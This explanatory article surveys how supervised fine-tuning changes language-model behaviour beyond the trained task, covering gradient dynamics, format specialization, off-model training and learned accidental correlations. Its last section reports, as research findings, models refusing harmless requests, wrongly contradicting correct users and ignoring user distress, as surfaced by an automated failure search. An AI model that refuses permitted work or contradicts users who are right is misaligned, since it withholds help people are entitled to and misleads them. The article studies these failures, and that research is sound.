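# How supervised fine-tuning changes a language model's outputs beyond the task it was trained on

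## What fine-tuning does to the probabilities of a model's outputs

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the further training of an existing language model on pairs of prompts and example answers. Developers use it to turn a general text predictor into a chat assistant, or to teach an assistant one particular job, such as sorting support tickets. The job they want the data to teach is the target task. The example answers always have other features too, such as a typical length, a tone, a common opening, and perhaps frequent bullet points. A fine-tuned model often carries some of these features over to prompts that have nothing to do with the target task. Any change in behaviour that fine-tuning causes on these unrelated prompts is a side effect.

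### Next-token probabilities and sampling

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text as context, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the context "So long and thanks for", after which their model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the context and runs the model again. With "all" now in place, "the" gets 0.77. (The program can also skip the dice and take the most probable token every time. This is greedy decoding, and it will matter below.)

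A model has only probabilities for its next token, not a stored answer to the prompt. Each token drawn changes the probabilities of everything after it, so a different first word can lead to a different answer. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, analyses only the first generated token, citing earlier evidence that it largely determines whether a model refuses.

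### The loss, and what one training step does

Training needs a number that measures how badly the model currently predicts the example answer. For a prompt $x$ and an example answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, SFT uses

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives with its current weights $\theta$, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the example answer before position $t$. A token with a probability of nearly 100% adds almost nothing to the sum, while a token at 2% adds about 3.9. Each training step changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the total.

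Pretraining, the first and much longer training on general text, uses the same loss. According to the *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter of the RLHF Book, an online textbook, SFT differs in practice by leaving the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so that the model learns to produce answers rather than questions, and by taking smaller steps. The open model OLMo 2, for example, had a peak learning rate of 0.0003 in pretraining and 0.00001 in SFT.

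To see what a step does to individual tokens, one has to go back a stage. Before the model outputs probabilities it computes a raw score for each token, the logit, and a function named softmax converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, write the gradient of the loss with respect to the logit $z_k$ of token $k$ as

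$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_k} = p_k - Q_k$$

where $p_k$ is the model's probability for the token and $Q_k$ is the target: 1 for the token in the example answer, 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. Training moves against the gradient. The shown token's logit therefore gets an upward push of $1 - p$, and every other logit gets a downward push equal to that token's own probability.

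Training raises the probability of the shown token and lowers the combined probability of the others, though an individual token among them can still gain. Suppose the shown token starts at 5%, a second token at 90% and a third at 5%. Nearly all of the downward push falls on the second token, and the third gains some of the probability that the second loses.

This gradient is computed the same way for tokens that matter to the task and tokens that only affect the wording. In a hypothetical example, suppose a training prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the example answer is "Great question! The capital is Canberra." The model already gives "Canberra" a probability of 97% at its position in the answer, but gives "Great" only 2% as the first word. The push on "Canberra" is then 0.03 and the push on "Great" is 0.98, about thirty times as strong. When the model already predicts a dataset's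 facts well, much of the training signal can come from the phrasing.

Xie and colleagues criticize SFT in general for putting 100% of the target probability on the token that the writer of the example answer chose. They argue that this token is rarely the only valid one, since most prompts allow several phrasings and styles. Their alternative gives part of the target probability to other plausible tokens, and they report better results with it in all ten combinations of model and reasoning dataset that they tried.

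### Why the change spreads to other prompts

All prompts pass through the same weights. There is no separate compartment for support tickets, so a step that makes one example answer more probable also shifts the outputs on other prompts, by a little or by a lot. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, study exactly this influence of one example on another, and Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis, derives the formula for it at length. Take one step on a training example $(x_u, y_u)$ and then look at a different input $x_o$:

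$$\Delta \log \pi(y \mid x_o) = -\eta\, \mathcal{A}(x_o)\, \mathcal{K}(x_o, x_u)\, \mathcal{G}(x_u, y_u) + O(\eta^2)$$

The left side is the change in log-probability of each possible next token on $x_o$, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. For a small step, the change in an output is roughly its derivative with respect to the weights times the change in the weights, and the change in the weights is $-\eta$ times the gradient of the loss on the training example. Both the output and the loss depend on the weights through the logits, so the chain rule splits each derivative into two parts, and the four parts group into three factors.

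$\mathcal{G}$ is the gradient from the last section, the model's prediction minus the target. It drives the update and gets smaller as the model learns the example.

The term $\mathcal{K}$, called the empirical neural tangent kernel, determines how much of the push carries over from one input to the other. It is the product of the gradients of the logits at the two inputs, taken with respect to the weights. $\mathcal{K}$ is large when the logits at both inputs depend on the same weights in the same way, and nothing carries over when their gradients are at right angles. It measures how similarly the model processes two inputs, which often but not always matches how similar a person would judge their topics to be. In Ren's demonstration with handwritten digits, one step on a picture of a 4 made the label "4" more probable for a picture of a 9, and hardly changed the prediction for a 0.

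The matrix $\mathcal{A} = I - \mathbf{1}p^\top$ subtracts the average push from each token's push, where the average is weighted by the model's current probabilities on $x_o$. Since probabilities must sum to one, a push that raises all logits equally leaves the probabilities unchanged.

An answer from a language model has many tokens, so the formula becomes a sum over the positions in the training answer, and $\mathcal{K}$ compares whole contexts, each made up of the prompt and the answer so far. A question about tax law and a request for a poem are about different subjects, but chat training puts both in the same layout, so at the first word of the answer both contexts end with the same marker for the assistant's turn. Judging from the formula, not from measurements, an opening phrase learned on one topic would probably spread to answers on other topics more than the difference in subject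 suggests.

Fine-tuning on a word in one context can make a model use it in unrelated ones. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025), a model trained on one text containing the colour word "vermilion" later used it to describe human skin, polluted water and sand. Of all the quantities measured before training, the keyword's probability correlated most robustly with how far it later spread. This fits the formula, where that probability sets the size of $\mathcal{G}$. *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) had already reported the same effect with a number. After training on a false statement that mammals first appeared on Earth 79 million years ago, a model gave 79 for their running speed and for the distance they travelled. Commonplace facts and randomly jumbled ones spread much less, so a new word in the data is not enough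 by itself to cause the effect.

Ren also tested the SFT version of the formula on models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 training examples from each of two conversation datasets. For 500 of the training prompts, Ren tracked the probabilities of the example answer and of other answers prepared for comparison. The example answer's probability rose throughout training. The probability of its paraphrases rose at first and then fell. Their similarity to the example answer raises their probability early on, but once $\mathcal{G}$ has faded, the example answer's growing share of the probability lowers theirs. The probability of scrambled versions fell steadily.

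More oddly, the probability of answering one training question with the answer to a different training question kept rising, although such an answer makes no sense there. Ren's explanation is that training raises the probability of these answers in two ways, because the model also trains on them with their proper prompts. Ren offers this as a hypothesis about one kind of hallucination, in which phrases that were right in one setting turn up in another. The result may also be relevant to side effects, but Ren measured the probabilities of prepared answers, not how often the models wrote them, and the prompts all came from the training set.

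This analysis rests on a formula for one small step, while real fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands. If $\mathcal{K}$ changed completely during training, we could infer little about the last step from the first. The evidence so far supports the formula fairly well. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found across 14 language tasks that fine-tuning often behaves as a fixed $\mathcal{K}$ would predict when the task takes the form of filling in a missing word. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that $\mathcal{K}$ changes in size during fine-tuning but barely in direction, with a cosine similarity to its starting value above 0.99 (1 would mean the same direction). Ren's argument requires only that the ranking of which inputs an example influences most stays roughly the same. *Why Reinforcement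 Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) credits Ren and Sutherland with confirming this for language models. But Ren concedes that the neglected higher-order terms can matter over a long run, so the formula is best taken as a guide to direction and relative size.

Fine-tuning on a narrow task also changes parts of a model's internal processing that are unrelated to the task. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on four narrow tasks. The model's internal activations kept almost the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.96 or more. Chopra then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an activation into a few features that people can interpret, and found larger changes. For the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the similarity of these features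 in a late layer dropped to 0.557. Across the tasks, fine-tuning also disrupted features unrelated to the training. The study covers one small model and used a language model to sort the features into categories, so the exact figures are tentative.

### How a small shift becomes a visible habit

A stock phrase might have a 2% probability of occurring at each of ten places in an answer. If training adds 2 to its log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, at every place, the odds are multiplied by $e^2$, about 7.4, and the probability at each place rises from 2% to about 13%. (Adding 2 to a token's logit while leaving the other logits unchanged adds 2 to its log-odds.) If the ten places are independent, the chance that the answer contains the phrase at least once rises from $1 - 0.98^{10}$, about 18%, to about 75%.

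An unrelated prompt will usually get less than the full shift, depending on $\mathcal{K}$. Smaller shifts still show:

| Added to the log-odds | Probability at each place | Chance of at least one use in ten places |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 28% |
| 1 | 5.3% | 42% |
| 2 | 13% | 75% |

A phrase's starting probability matters as much as the size of the shift. A phrase that began at 0.01% would, after the full shift of 2, appear in fewer than one answer in a hundred, too rarely for anyone to notice. Treating each use of a phrase as independent is also a simplification, because once the model has used a phrase, it is part of the context and can make a second use more or less likely.

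Such a phrase is a surface pattern, a feature of an output that one can recognise without judging whether the output is right. Other surface patterns include a word, an opening phrase, a length, a layout or a fixed set of labels. The pattern rate is the share of outputs that contain the pattern, for a stated set of prompts and sampling settings. In the example, it rises from 18% to 75%. The definition includes sampling settings because the same weights can produce a pattern rate of 75% or zero depending on them. Under greedy decoding, a phrase with a probability of 13% never appears if something else is more probable at each of the ten places.

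### Neighbouring methods

SFT is usually the first of several training stages after pretraining. Preference training gives the model two answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a scoring rule or another model grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

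Full fine-tuning updates all of a model's weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices alongside them. The account above should apply reasonably well to LoRA too, since there is a limit to how far LoRA's $\mathcal{K}$ can differ from that of full fine-tuning, according to an earlier proof cited in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026).

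### Three explanations of side effects

The formula explains why side effects are possible, but a developer cannot use it to predict which ones a given dataset will cause, because nobody can determine $\mathcal{K}$ by reading the examples. Researchers have proposed three broader explanations. The first is that fine-tuning changes only the format and style of a model's answers, not its knowledge. The second is that the model learns correlations between features of the training prompts and kinds of answers that the makers of the data did not intend to teach. The third is that the model infers the general character of an author who would write such answers, and then answers other prompts in that character too.

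They differ on two questions. The first is whether a pattern spreads beyond the context in which the model learned it. The second is what happens to the right answers when a fine-tuned model gets questions wrong that it used to get right. Those answers may be gone, or the new habit may only be hiding them, in which case a different prompt could bring them back.

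## The view that fine-tuning changes only format and style

If fine-tuning changes only format and style, its side effects occur when the model uses the trained format or style on prompts it doesn't suit. On this view, a fine-tuned model that starts to fail at something it used to do well should still have the ability in its weights, and some simple intervention should restore it.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

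*LIMA* (Zhou et al., 2023) contains the best-known statement of this view, the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model learns almost everything it knows in pretraining, and alignment, the later training that makes it an assistant, teaches it only "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". The main argument for the hypothesis was that about 1,000 carefully chosen examples can turn a base model, one that has only been pretrained, into a capable assistant, and these seem far too few to teach it history or arithmetic.

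Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2024), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared the probabilities a model gives to tokens before and after tuning. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, report that the shifts Lin's team found were mostly on stylistic tokens. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites further work in which the changes were concentrated in the first few tokens of an answer. Both results fit the previous section's gradient formula, in which much of the training signal can come from phrasing.

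The hypothesis has lacked a precise definition. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) notes that its defenders rely on three seemingly unrelated facts: that a few examples are enough to adapt a model, that changing a few parameters is enough, and that a good prompt can be enough without training. Terms like "knowledge" and "capabilities" also lack agreed definitions, which critics have used against the hypothesis. The paper proposes a definition from algorithmic information theory. For side effects, a narrower version is enough, in which an ability counts as still present if a prompt, a few more samples or a little unrelated training brings it back.

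Most of the recent argument is about reasoning data, where the example answers are long worked solutions. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, covers studies on both sides. In one, training on just 10 examples with corrupted content substantially improved a model's reasoning. The model could not have learned correct mathematics from incorrect examples, so it presumably picked up the habit of working in steps. Other studies in the survey argue that SFT does widen the range of problems a model can solve.

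*Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) offers evidence both for and against the format view. SFT on solutions with errors made models worse at mathematics, and the larger the share of corrupted solutions, the worse they got. This held for all six types of error tested, and an error in the first equation did more harm than one in the last. The content of the examples therefore matters, which contradicts a strict version of the format view. But subsequent reinforcement learning brought performance back to nearly the level of models trained on correct solutions, however much of the data was corrupt. Initializing models on a few samples that showed only form, corrupted or not, also worked better than initializing them on correct solutions to grade-school problems. Reinforcement learning can teach new abilities as well as uncover hidden ones, so the recovery is weaker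 evidence for a hidden ability than it may seem.

Results can also depend on the length of training. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, a 2026 paper, reports that performance outside the training domain first dips and later climbs above that of the base model, so anyone who stops training at the dip will report damage. A general habit of reasoning at greater length could produce the later gain without any new knowledge, so the gain does not necessarily refute the format view.

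### Format specialization

The clearest case of a surface pattern taking over a model completely is an older one. In *Two-Stage LLM Fine-Tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned mT5 XXL, a multilingual Google model with 13 billion parameters, on RTE, a dataset of about 2,500 sentence pairs. In this task, called textual entailment, the model has to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the answer is always "True" or "False". As training went on, they also tested the model on trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset, using one-shot prompts, in which a solved example before each question showed what an answer should look like.

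After 300 fine-tuning steps, 90% of the answers to the trivia questions were "True" or "False". With one-shot prompts for English-to-German translation, more than 99% of the outputs were "True" or "False" after 500 steps. When asked to summarize an article about a Formula 1 race in one sentence, the fine-tuned model wrote "True". Wang and colleagues named this format specialization, meaning that the model uses the output format of its training task on tasks that need a different one.

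Their scores on other tasks show how far this went. The last column belongs to their remedy, which comes below.

| One-shot task | Before training | After ordinary SFT on RTE | After two-stage training on RTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, exact matches (%) | 17.58 | 0.15 | 17.64 |
| Web questions, exact matches (%) | 9.70 | 0.05 | 11.07 |
| English–German translation (BLEU) | 3.97 | 0.00 | 2.02 |
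| News summaries (Rouge-2) | 6.41 | 0.00 | 7.02 |
| CB, another entailment task, accuracy (%) | 46.43 | 73.21 | 66.07 |

BLEU and Rouge-2 measure how many word sequences an output shares with a reference text. Scores on six of the eight evaluation tasks fell to about zero. The other two tasks were CB and a task on word meanings, which both call for the same sort of label as RTE. The average over all eight fell only from 17.5 to 15.4, which obscures most of these losses. Even when the prompt included four solved trivia questions, the fine-tuned model answered only 0.11% correctly.

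Wang and colleagues define format broadly, to include the output's language, typical length, style and punctuation. After SFT on English–French translation, the model answered a request for German with a fluent French sentence. When given a trivia-style question, it repeated the question over and over, perhaps because a translation also restates its input. Such a broad definition makes it easy to blame format for a failure.

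Wang and colleagues also tested when the model learns the format. They made a second copy of RTE with randomly shuffled labels, from which a model can still learn that an answer is "True" or "False", but not which sentence pairs deserve which label. They then computed the gradient on the same sentence pairs with the real labels and with the shuffled ones, and took the cosine between the two. At the start of training the cosine was close to 1, so the first update would have been nearly the same with random labels. By step 400 it had fallen to about 0.2, and by then nearly every answer on the trivia prompts was "True" or "False".

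Their explanation is that all the examples share a format, so its signal adds up across the data and outweighs subtler ones. The gradient formula suggests the same. While other outputs still hold much of the probability, training raises the probability of both labels on average and lowers that of everything else, almost regardless of which label is right. Once the two labels hold nearly all of the probability, the model only has to learn to choose between them, and the real and shuffled labels push that choice in different directions.

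The effect depends on the training task. In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a small open model, on single tasks that were either classification, where the answer is a label, or generation, where it is a longer text. Models trained on classification scored 61.4% lower on generation tasks on average, while models trained on generation showed no significant change on classification. Sun and Dredze acknowledge that part of the difference comes from the scoring. For classification, they compared the probabilities of the possible labels, so a model could score well without ever writing one. The base model also scored at chance level on those tasks, so its scores had little room to fall.

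The strength of the training also matters, since mild training on a narrow dataset can leave general performance mostly intact. In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a smaller learning rate substantially reduces the loss of general performance.

### Putting the format into a removable prompt

If the model learns the format first, it could learn the format somewhere else. Wang and colleagues base their two-stage remedy, ProMoT, on this idea.

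1. They freeze the model and train only a soft prompt, a sequence of 100 numerical vectors that goes in front of every input, where the embeddings of ordinary words would go. This lasts 5,000 steps.
2. They freeze the soft prompt, leave it attached, and fine-tune the model itself for 1,000 steps. The prompt already supplies the format, so the model's own weights should mostly learn what the prompt could not.

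For the trained task, a user keeps the soft prompt. For tasks in another format, the user removes it.

ProMoT was slightly more accurate than ordinary SFT on RTE, at 92.8% against 92.1%. The model matched its original performance on the trivia questions and exceeded it on summaries, but recovered only about half of its score on translation into German. Two-stage training on English–French translation also improved the model's translation between other language pairs. Its BLEU score rose from 4.0 to 15.5 for English–German and from 1.8 to 18.5 for English–Romanian, while ordinary SFT on the same data lowered both scores to below 1. The content of the French data was therefore useful for German, but after ordinary SFT the model's tendency to answer in French hid this benefit.

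The order of the stages is essential. When Wang and colleagues trained the soft prompt and the model together, the model answered 0.75% of the trivia questions correctly. Using a soft prompt with fixed random values did no better, and putting a solved example in ordinary words before every training input led to even lower accuracy.

The soft prompt may hold more than format. With the model frozen, the soft prompt alone reached 91.3% on RTE, so it must have learned most of the task, leaving little for stage two to change. The gains in German and Romanian show that the weights learned something useful in the translation experiment, but the good results for RTE could also be explained by the weights barely changing. Two-stage training also does not always work this well. On PaLM 8B, which has the decoder-only design of today's chat models, ordinary SFT on the French data cut the average score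 from 26.1 to 17.8, and the two-stage version still cut it to 22.4.

A larger gap in the argument is that ProMoT prevents the damage, so it provides little evidence about a model that has already been damaged. Nobody checked whether the trivia knowledge was still in the model that answered "True" to everything. Checking requires trying to restore the lost ability in a damaged model.

### Training on another model's answers

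In May 2026 a group of researchers fine-tuned models on off-model data, which means answers written by a different model from the one in training. Developers often use such data because a strong model can write thousands of example answers cheaply. The researchers had one model, the teacher, answer prompts from Alpaca, a collection of everyday chat requests. They used LoRA to fine-tune another model, the student, on those answers, and tested it on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks. They repeated the experiment with a range of teachers and students.

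The students mostly kept their scores on MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions, and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows simple instructions. On the competition problems in MATH-500 and on harder olympiad problems, some students' scores fell a great deal and others' much less. An MMLU answer is a single token, while an olympiad problem takes a long chain of reasoning. Within MATH-500, too, the losses were larger on the harder problems. Removing the few easy maths questions in Alpaca made no difference, so training on chat data without any maths still made the students worse at it.

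The researchers tested four hypotheses about the cause.

Imitation of a weaker teacher does not seem to fully explain why student models get worse after training on chat answers. Under this explanation, the student infers from the answers how capable their author is, then reasons at that level. But Alibaba's Qwen models also got worse after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are stronger than they are. A line fitted to the student's decline against the difference in ability also predicted a substantial decline when teacher and student were equally good. Teacher quality may still play some part, but the correlation between the ability difference and the decline came mostly from the Llama models, which are weak at mathematics and tended to make other models worse when used as teachers. Without them, the correlation dropped to 0.39.

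**The improbability of the text seems to explain little of the damage.** Fitting very improbable text might disrupt a model's weights, but the damage correlated only weakly with the perplexity of the teacher's answers, which measures how improbable they are according to a model. The researchers also trained students on lists of three-digit numbers from the same teacher. These lists had higher perplexity than the chat answers but did much less harm.

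The student's drop in mathematical ability does not appear to come from SFT adding noise to its weights, since that should make it worse in every context. In one experiment, a tag in the system prompt, the block of instructions that precedes a conversation, marked each training example as mode A or mode B. Half of the data paired mode A with the student's own answers, and the other half paired mode B with the teacher's. After training, the student was bad at mathematics in mode B but as good as before in mode A.

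This is some of the best evidence for the format view. The same weights solved olympiad problems or failed at them depending on a tag, so training cannot have removed the ability. However, half of the training data consisted of the student's own answers, which may have protected an ability that ordinary off-model training would have destroyed. This makes the tests of the last hypothesis more important, because in those the damage came first.

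Qwen models normally lay out their mathematics with headings and typeset formulas, but they stopped after training on answers from Llama 3.1 8B, which rarely does this in chat. The researchers think that a model learns to reason well only in its own style, and that training on another model's answers (off-model SFT) makes it reason in an unfamiliar one. To try to reverse the change, they briefly trained the damaged models on their own answers to ordinary chat requests, written before the off-model SFT. This usually restored most of the lost performance quickly. Such answers don't teach a model to solve olympiad problems, so the skill must have survived the off-model SFT.

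Other tests supported the same conclusion. When the researchers began a damaged Qwen model's solution with a few lines from its undamaged version, its accuracy recovered much faster than that of Llama models given the same lines, so the lines helped by more than revealing part of the solution. Some Qwen3 models can also produce hidden reasoning before they answer, and this can be switched on or off. The students lost less accuracy when it was off during the off-model training and on during the test. Inoculation prompting, which asks for the teacher's style in the training prompts, helped some students and not others.

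The researchers themselves call each piece of evidence for the style hypothesis weak and rest their case on the combination. Some results fit it less well:

- Students had up to 64 attempts at each olympiad problem. If training had only made good solutions rarer, a damaged student should catch up with its old self given enough attempts. The gap narrowed but did not close.
- Reinforcement learning on olympiad problems did not restore performance consistently.
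- With full fine-tuning instead of LoRA, Llama 3.3 70B was worse in both modes of the tag test, and training on its own answers did not bring it all the way back. The researchers suggest that it could not easily tell its own answers from those of its smaller relative. The Qwen students recovered fully.
- Students that trained on their own answers in pirate speech lost almost nothing, except on IFEval, which penalizes that way of talking.

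The pirate result is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis if "style" means vocabulary and tone. Perhaps a model that talks like a pirate still breaks a problem into its usual steps, and only a change to those steps does harm. The hypothesis could then still hold, but it would be less about format, because the order in which a model checks its work is as much a skill as a style.

Two months later, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) controlled for the content of the answers in a follow-up, *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. They had GPT-4.1 and the student itself, Qwen3.5-4B, each rewrite the same set of GPT-4.1 answers, then trained the student on each version. The student kept more of its accuracy on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, when trained on its own rewrites than on GPT-4.1's. Rewrites by Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger teacher, also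 lowered its accuracy, while rewrites by a larger Qwen model lowered it about as little as the student's own. The loss seems to depend on how close the writing is to the student's, as the style hypothesis predicts. However, the student also learned the intended behaviour less strongly from its own rewrites.

Mixing some of the student model's own answers into the training data can help it learn a new behaviour with less loss of accuracy. De la Fuente and Conmy fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on Claude Opus answers meant to reduce self-interested misbehaviour, along with generic requests answered by Qwen itself. The model kept the target behaviour and most of its GPQA accuracy. When Claude Sonnet answered the same generic requests instead, the accuracy did not recover, so the extra prompts alone do not explain the result.

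Further training can easily undo a shallow change, even when the developer wants to keep it. When de la Fuente and Conmy further trained a finished model with the target behaviour on its own answers to unrelated requests, its GPQA accuracy rose but the behaviour faded. At the worst point, the model had lost 88% of its improvement in the behaviour over the original model. A version first trained on synthetic documents about the intended values lost only 39%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

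Some developers now try to separate style from substance token by token. In the method from *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026), a teacher model and a student model take turns writing each training answer. The teacher supplies the tokens that carry the reasoning and the student supplies those that carry only style, so the student has less of the teacher's style to learn. The method assumes that one can tell style tokens from reasoning tokens, which the pirate result gives some reason to doubt. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* compares SFT with reinforcement learning and draws a similar lesson. Skills transferred best to other domains when the model trained on its own outputs, whichever method was used.

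### Where in the model the change sits

If SFT changed only the presentation, the change might be expected near the end of the network, where the model turns its internal state into words. Zhao and colleagues compared the base and SFT versions of Mistral 7B and of OLMo 2 models from 1 to 32 billion parameters, layer by layer. In the largest model, a score for how similar the two versions' internal activations were (1 would mean the same structure) stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 in the final layer. The weights also changed most in the late layers. In a fine-tuning run on the 13-billion-parameter model, the update was roughly twice as large in the last layer as in the early layers.

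The large changes in the late layers fit the format view, but they also fit other views, because any change in what a model writes, whether to a heading or a fact, has to pass through those layers. Zhao and colleagues interpret the changes as new information overwriting old, which is nearly the opposite of a cosmetic adjustment.

They also swapped blocks of layers between the base and SFT versions to see which ones affect performance. On MMLU, swapping the first or the last fifth of the layers lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 0.001 or 0.002, and swapping middle layers raised it by 0.003. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, so they don't show which layers matter.

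Zhao and colleagues found larger effects in their training experiments, where they divided each model into five segments and trained LoRA matrices in only some of them, keeping the number of trainable parameters about the same. On grade-school maths problems, OLMo 2 7B scored 37.5% with LoRA in one upper-middle segment, against 28% with LoRA everywhere. The 1-billion-parameter model scored 13.5% when only the last segment was trained, against 19% for all layers. The last segment was one of the worst places to train, although it should have been a good one if fine-tuning only taught the model to present existing solutions in the right format.

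Studies of a model's internal features are also divided. According to *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models*, SFT for reasoning repurposes some features that the base model already has and suppresses others. Strengthening the relevant features in the base model, without any training, raised its performance by 3.46%. This supports the idea that the base model had the ability before fine-tuning.

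In the study of Gemma 3 1B discussed in the previous section, Chopra sorted the features that fine-tuning had switched on or off into categories. After SFT on grade-school maths, 35% of the affected features in a late layer related to layout and conversational manner. Another 25% related to computer code, although the data contained none, and 15% to reasoning. Chopra suggests that models use the code features as general scaffolding for structured text. If so, these features might also count as format. Training the model to refuse harmful requests was the exception to the pattern of more changes in late layers, with 30 affected features in an early layer and 10 in a late one. All these counts are small, and the 25% is only five features out of 20.

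## The view that models learn accidental correlations in the training data

In the tag experiment from the last section, researchers put a tag in the system prompt that controlled how well a student model reasoned. According to the second explanation of side effects, many features of ordinary training data act as tags by accident, such as a formal word, the way a question is asked or typesetting, and the model learns to vary its behaviour according to them.

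*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case that models learn accidental correlations in their training data. Developers assemble a chat assistant's training data from separate sets, such as one for writing code, one for refusing dangerous requests and one for contradicting users who are wrong. Each set has its own makers and sources, so its prompts tend to share a wording and a layout. If the coding prompts happen to use unusually formal words, then formal words predict code across the combined data. Nothing in the examples marks this correlation as accidental, and they rarely show when the model should not use the behaviour they teach.

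When Murray and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, whether 5+8=13, it said no, then gave 13 as the correct answer. They think some feature of the question triggered a habit of contradicting the user. When the larger Claude Opus 4.5 received a message from a parent who had accidentally locked their son in his room, it treated the message as a riddle and answered that the solution was a donkey.

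This view predicts less consistent side effects than the format view does. The model in the last section that had learned to answer "True" or "False" did so on almost any prompt, whereas a behaviour that depends on an accidental correlation should appear only when the feature that triggers it is present. Haiku's habit does vary with the wording. Murray and colleagues tried dozens of versions of a similar question, 20 times each. Haiku said no every time to "Is 2+5=7?" and to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?". Writing the 5 as 5.0 lowered the rate of "no" answers to 5%, while writing the 2 as 2.0 left it at 100%. They found no clear rule of syntax or formatting behind this. That counts slightly against a theory about triggers in the wording, although a model may well rely on features that people have no name for.

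### Searching for misplaced behaviour

Murray and colleagues built a search tool, SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures), to find such failures. It needs only a model's answers, so it also works on closed models. Whoever runs the search first writes a rubric describing the unwanted behaviour, such as telling users they are wrong when they are right. The search then repeats four steps.

1. SURF draws up to five attributes, which are short descriptions of a prompt such as "The query is in Russian". The stock of attributes came from the training prompts of Tülu 3, an open model.
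2. A language model writes a prompt that fits all the attributes drawn. A round usually produces 360 prompts.
3. The target model answers each prompt, and an LLM judge (a language model that scores outputs against the rubric) gives the answer 0 to 100 points. A score above 70 means a clear failure.
4. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts found so far and gives each attribute $a$ the weight

$$w(a) = \sum_{j} s_j \cdot \mathbf{1}[a \in A_j]$$

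Here $s_j$ is the score of kept prompt $j$ and $A_j$ is the set of attributes behind it, so an attribute gains weight with every bad answer it helped to produce. The next round draws attributes in proportion to these weights. A single search tends to settle on one kind of prompt, so Murray and colleagues usually ran 15 in parallel, for up to 20 rounds each. For example, they found a question about Article 33 of China's Veterans' Law that a model dismissed as "a fabricated jailbreak attempt" (a trick to get past its safety rules). The judge gave this response 91 points.

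The searches covered seven models, most from late 2025, and looked for five behaviours: refusing a harmless request, contradicting a user who is right, analysing a task while ignoring the user's distress, writing code that nobody needs, and bringing in irrelevant mathematics. For each search, the table gives the percentage of 75 outputs that violated the rubric.

| Model | Refusal | Contradiction | Analysis | Code | Maths |
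|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 52 | 12 | 28 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 39 | 91 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 9 | 39 | 32 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 23 | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 | 13 | 12 | 88 | 12 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100 | 13 | 60 | 4 | 24 |
| Tülu 3 | 97 | 85 | 100 | 47 | 13 |

SURF searches for failures and keeps the worst, so these percentages don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. Haiku's 100% means that the search could fill its list with unwarranted refusals, but Haiku might still refuse very few harmless requests from real users. A score of 0% is also weak evidence that a model doesn't have a problem. GPT-5.1 has 0% for code, yet the paper includes a case in which it answered some remarks about what to do in different weather with a Python program. Comparing the models is risky too, because each search ended up with different prompts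 and because Opus 4.5, which has some of the lowest scores, helped to judge the outputs.

The failures are repeatable. Murray and colleagues took the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches, reworded each prompt 20 times and sampled 100 answers to every version. In every search except the mathematics one, the average failure rate was in the tens of percent, and rewording lowered it only slightly. The trigger in these prompts is therefore often something that rewording doesn't change, such as the topic or the general manner.

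Most of these tests used no system prompt. When Murray and colleagues added the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, SURF found far fewer failures, and those it found were harder to reproduce. Users of the Claude apps would therefore see these failures less often than developers who use no system prompt.

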